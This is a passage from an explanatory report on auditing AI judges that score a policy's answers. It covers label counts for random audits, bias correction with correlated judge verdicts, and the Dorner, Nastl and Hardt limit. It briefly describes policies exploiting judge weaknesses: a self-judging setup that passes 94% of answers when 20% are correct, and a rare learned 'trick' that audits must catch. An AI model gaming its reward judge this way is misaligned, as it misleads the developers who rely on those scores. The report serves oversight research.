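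That figure still describes only the kinds of failures found so far. The first judge's 0.72 didn't predict the 0.07 that followed, and the third round added no new kind of test case. A policy trained against the final judge might expose another weakness that the 732 cases don't cover.

*Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, handles updates in a similar way. It looks for counterexamples before using a reward, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases, and freezes the reward while it is in use. Both methods avoid a target that changes during training, but the target becomes somewhat outdated within each round.

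### How many trusted labels does an audit need?

An audit compares the judge's verdicts with labels that developers trust, such as careful human judgments. The simplest kind labels a random sample of the policy's answers. If about 80% of the answers are good, estimating that share to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 680 labels, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 6,100.

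A large failure takes far fewer labels to detect than a small one. In the self-judging experiment on grade-school math, the judge passed 94% of the answers when only 20% were correct. Labeling 30 random answers would have given an accuracy estimate of roughly 20%, give or take 14 points, far below the judge's 94%.

The judge itself can reduce the number of labels needed. Developers let it score a very large number of answers, obtain trusted labels for a small random sample, and use the sample to correct for the judge's bias. If $n$ is the number of trusted labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between them and the judge's verdicts, a standard statistical result gives the number of labels the estimate is effectively worth:

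$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, this saving cannot exceed half the trusted labels, whatever method is used to correct the judge's bias.

For example, suppose a model answers questions with two options and is right 90% of the time. The judge also answers each question, and approves the model's answer if the two match. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, at least 10% of its verdicts are wrong. The most useful judge within that limit would reject all of the model's wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 trusted labels with the judge's verdicts are as useful as 1,800 without them. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the model would approve every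 answer, so its verdicts would not reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

Self-judging comes close to this second case when the policy and the judge share most of their errors. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is better at the task than the policy. A correlation of 0.82, like that of VeriFine's final judge, would make each trusted label worth about three. At a correlation of 0.07, each label is worth 1.005, so the judge adds practically nothing. Developers need labels for the current policy's answers to tell which case applies, because a correlation measured before the policy changed is a poor guide.

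The theorem is also about estimating an average, which can look acceptable even as a rare exploit spreads. If a policy has learned a trick that it uses in 1% of its answers, a random audit needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Selecting suspicious answers to label, as VeriFine does, finds such cases with far fewer labels. VeriFine's calibration cases can show what to fix, but they are unusual by design, so measuring how often the judge is wrong overall still requires a random sample.
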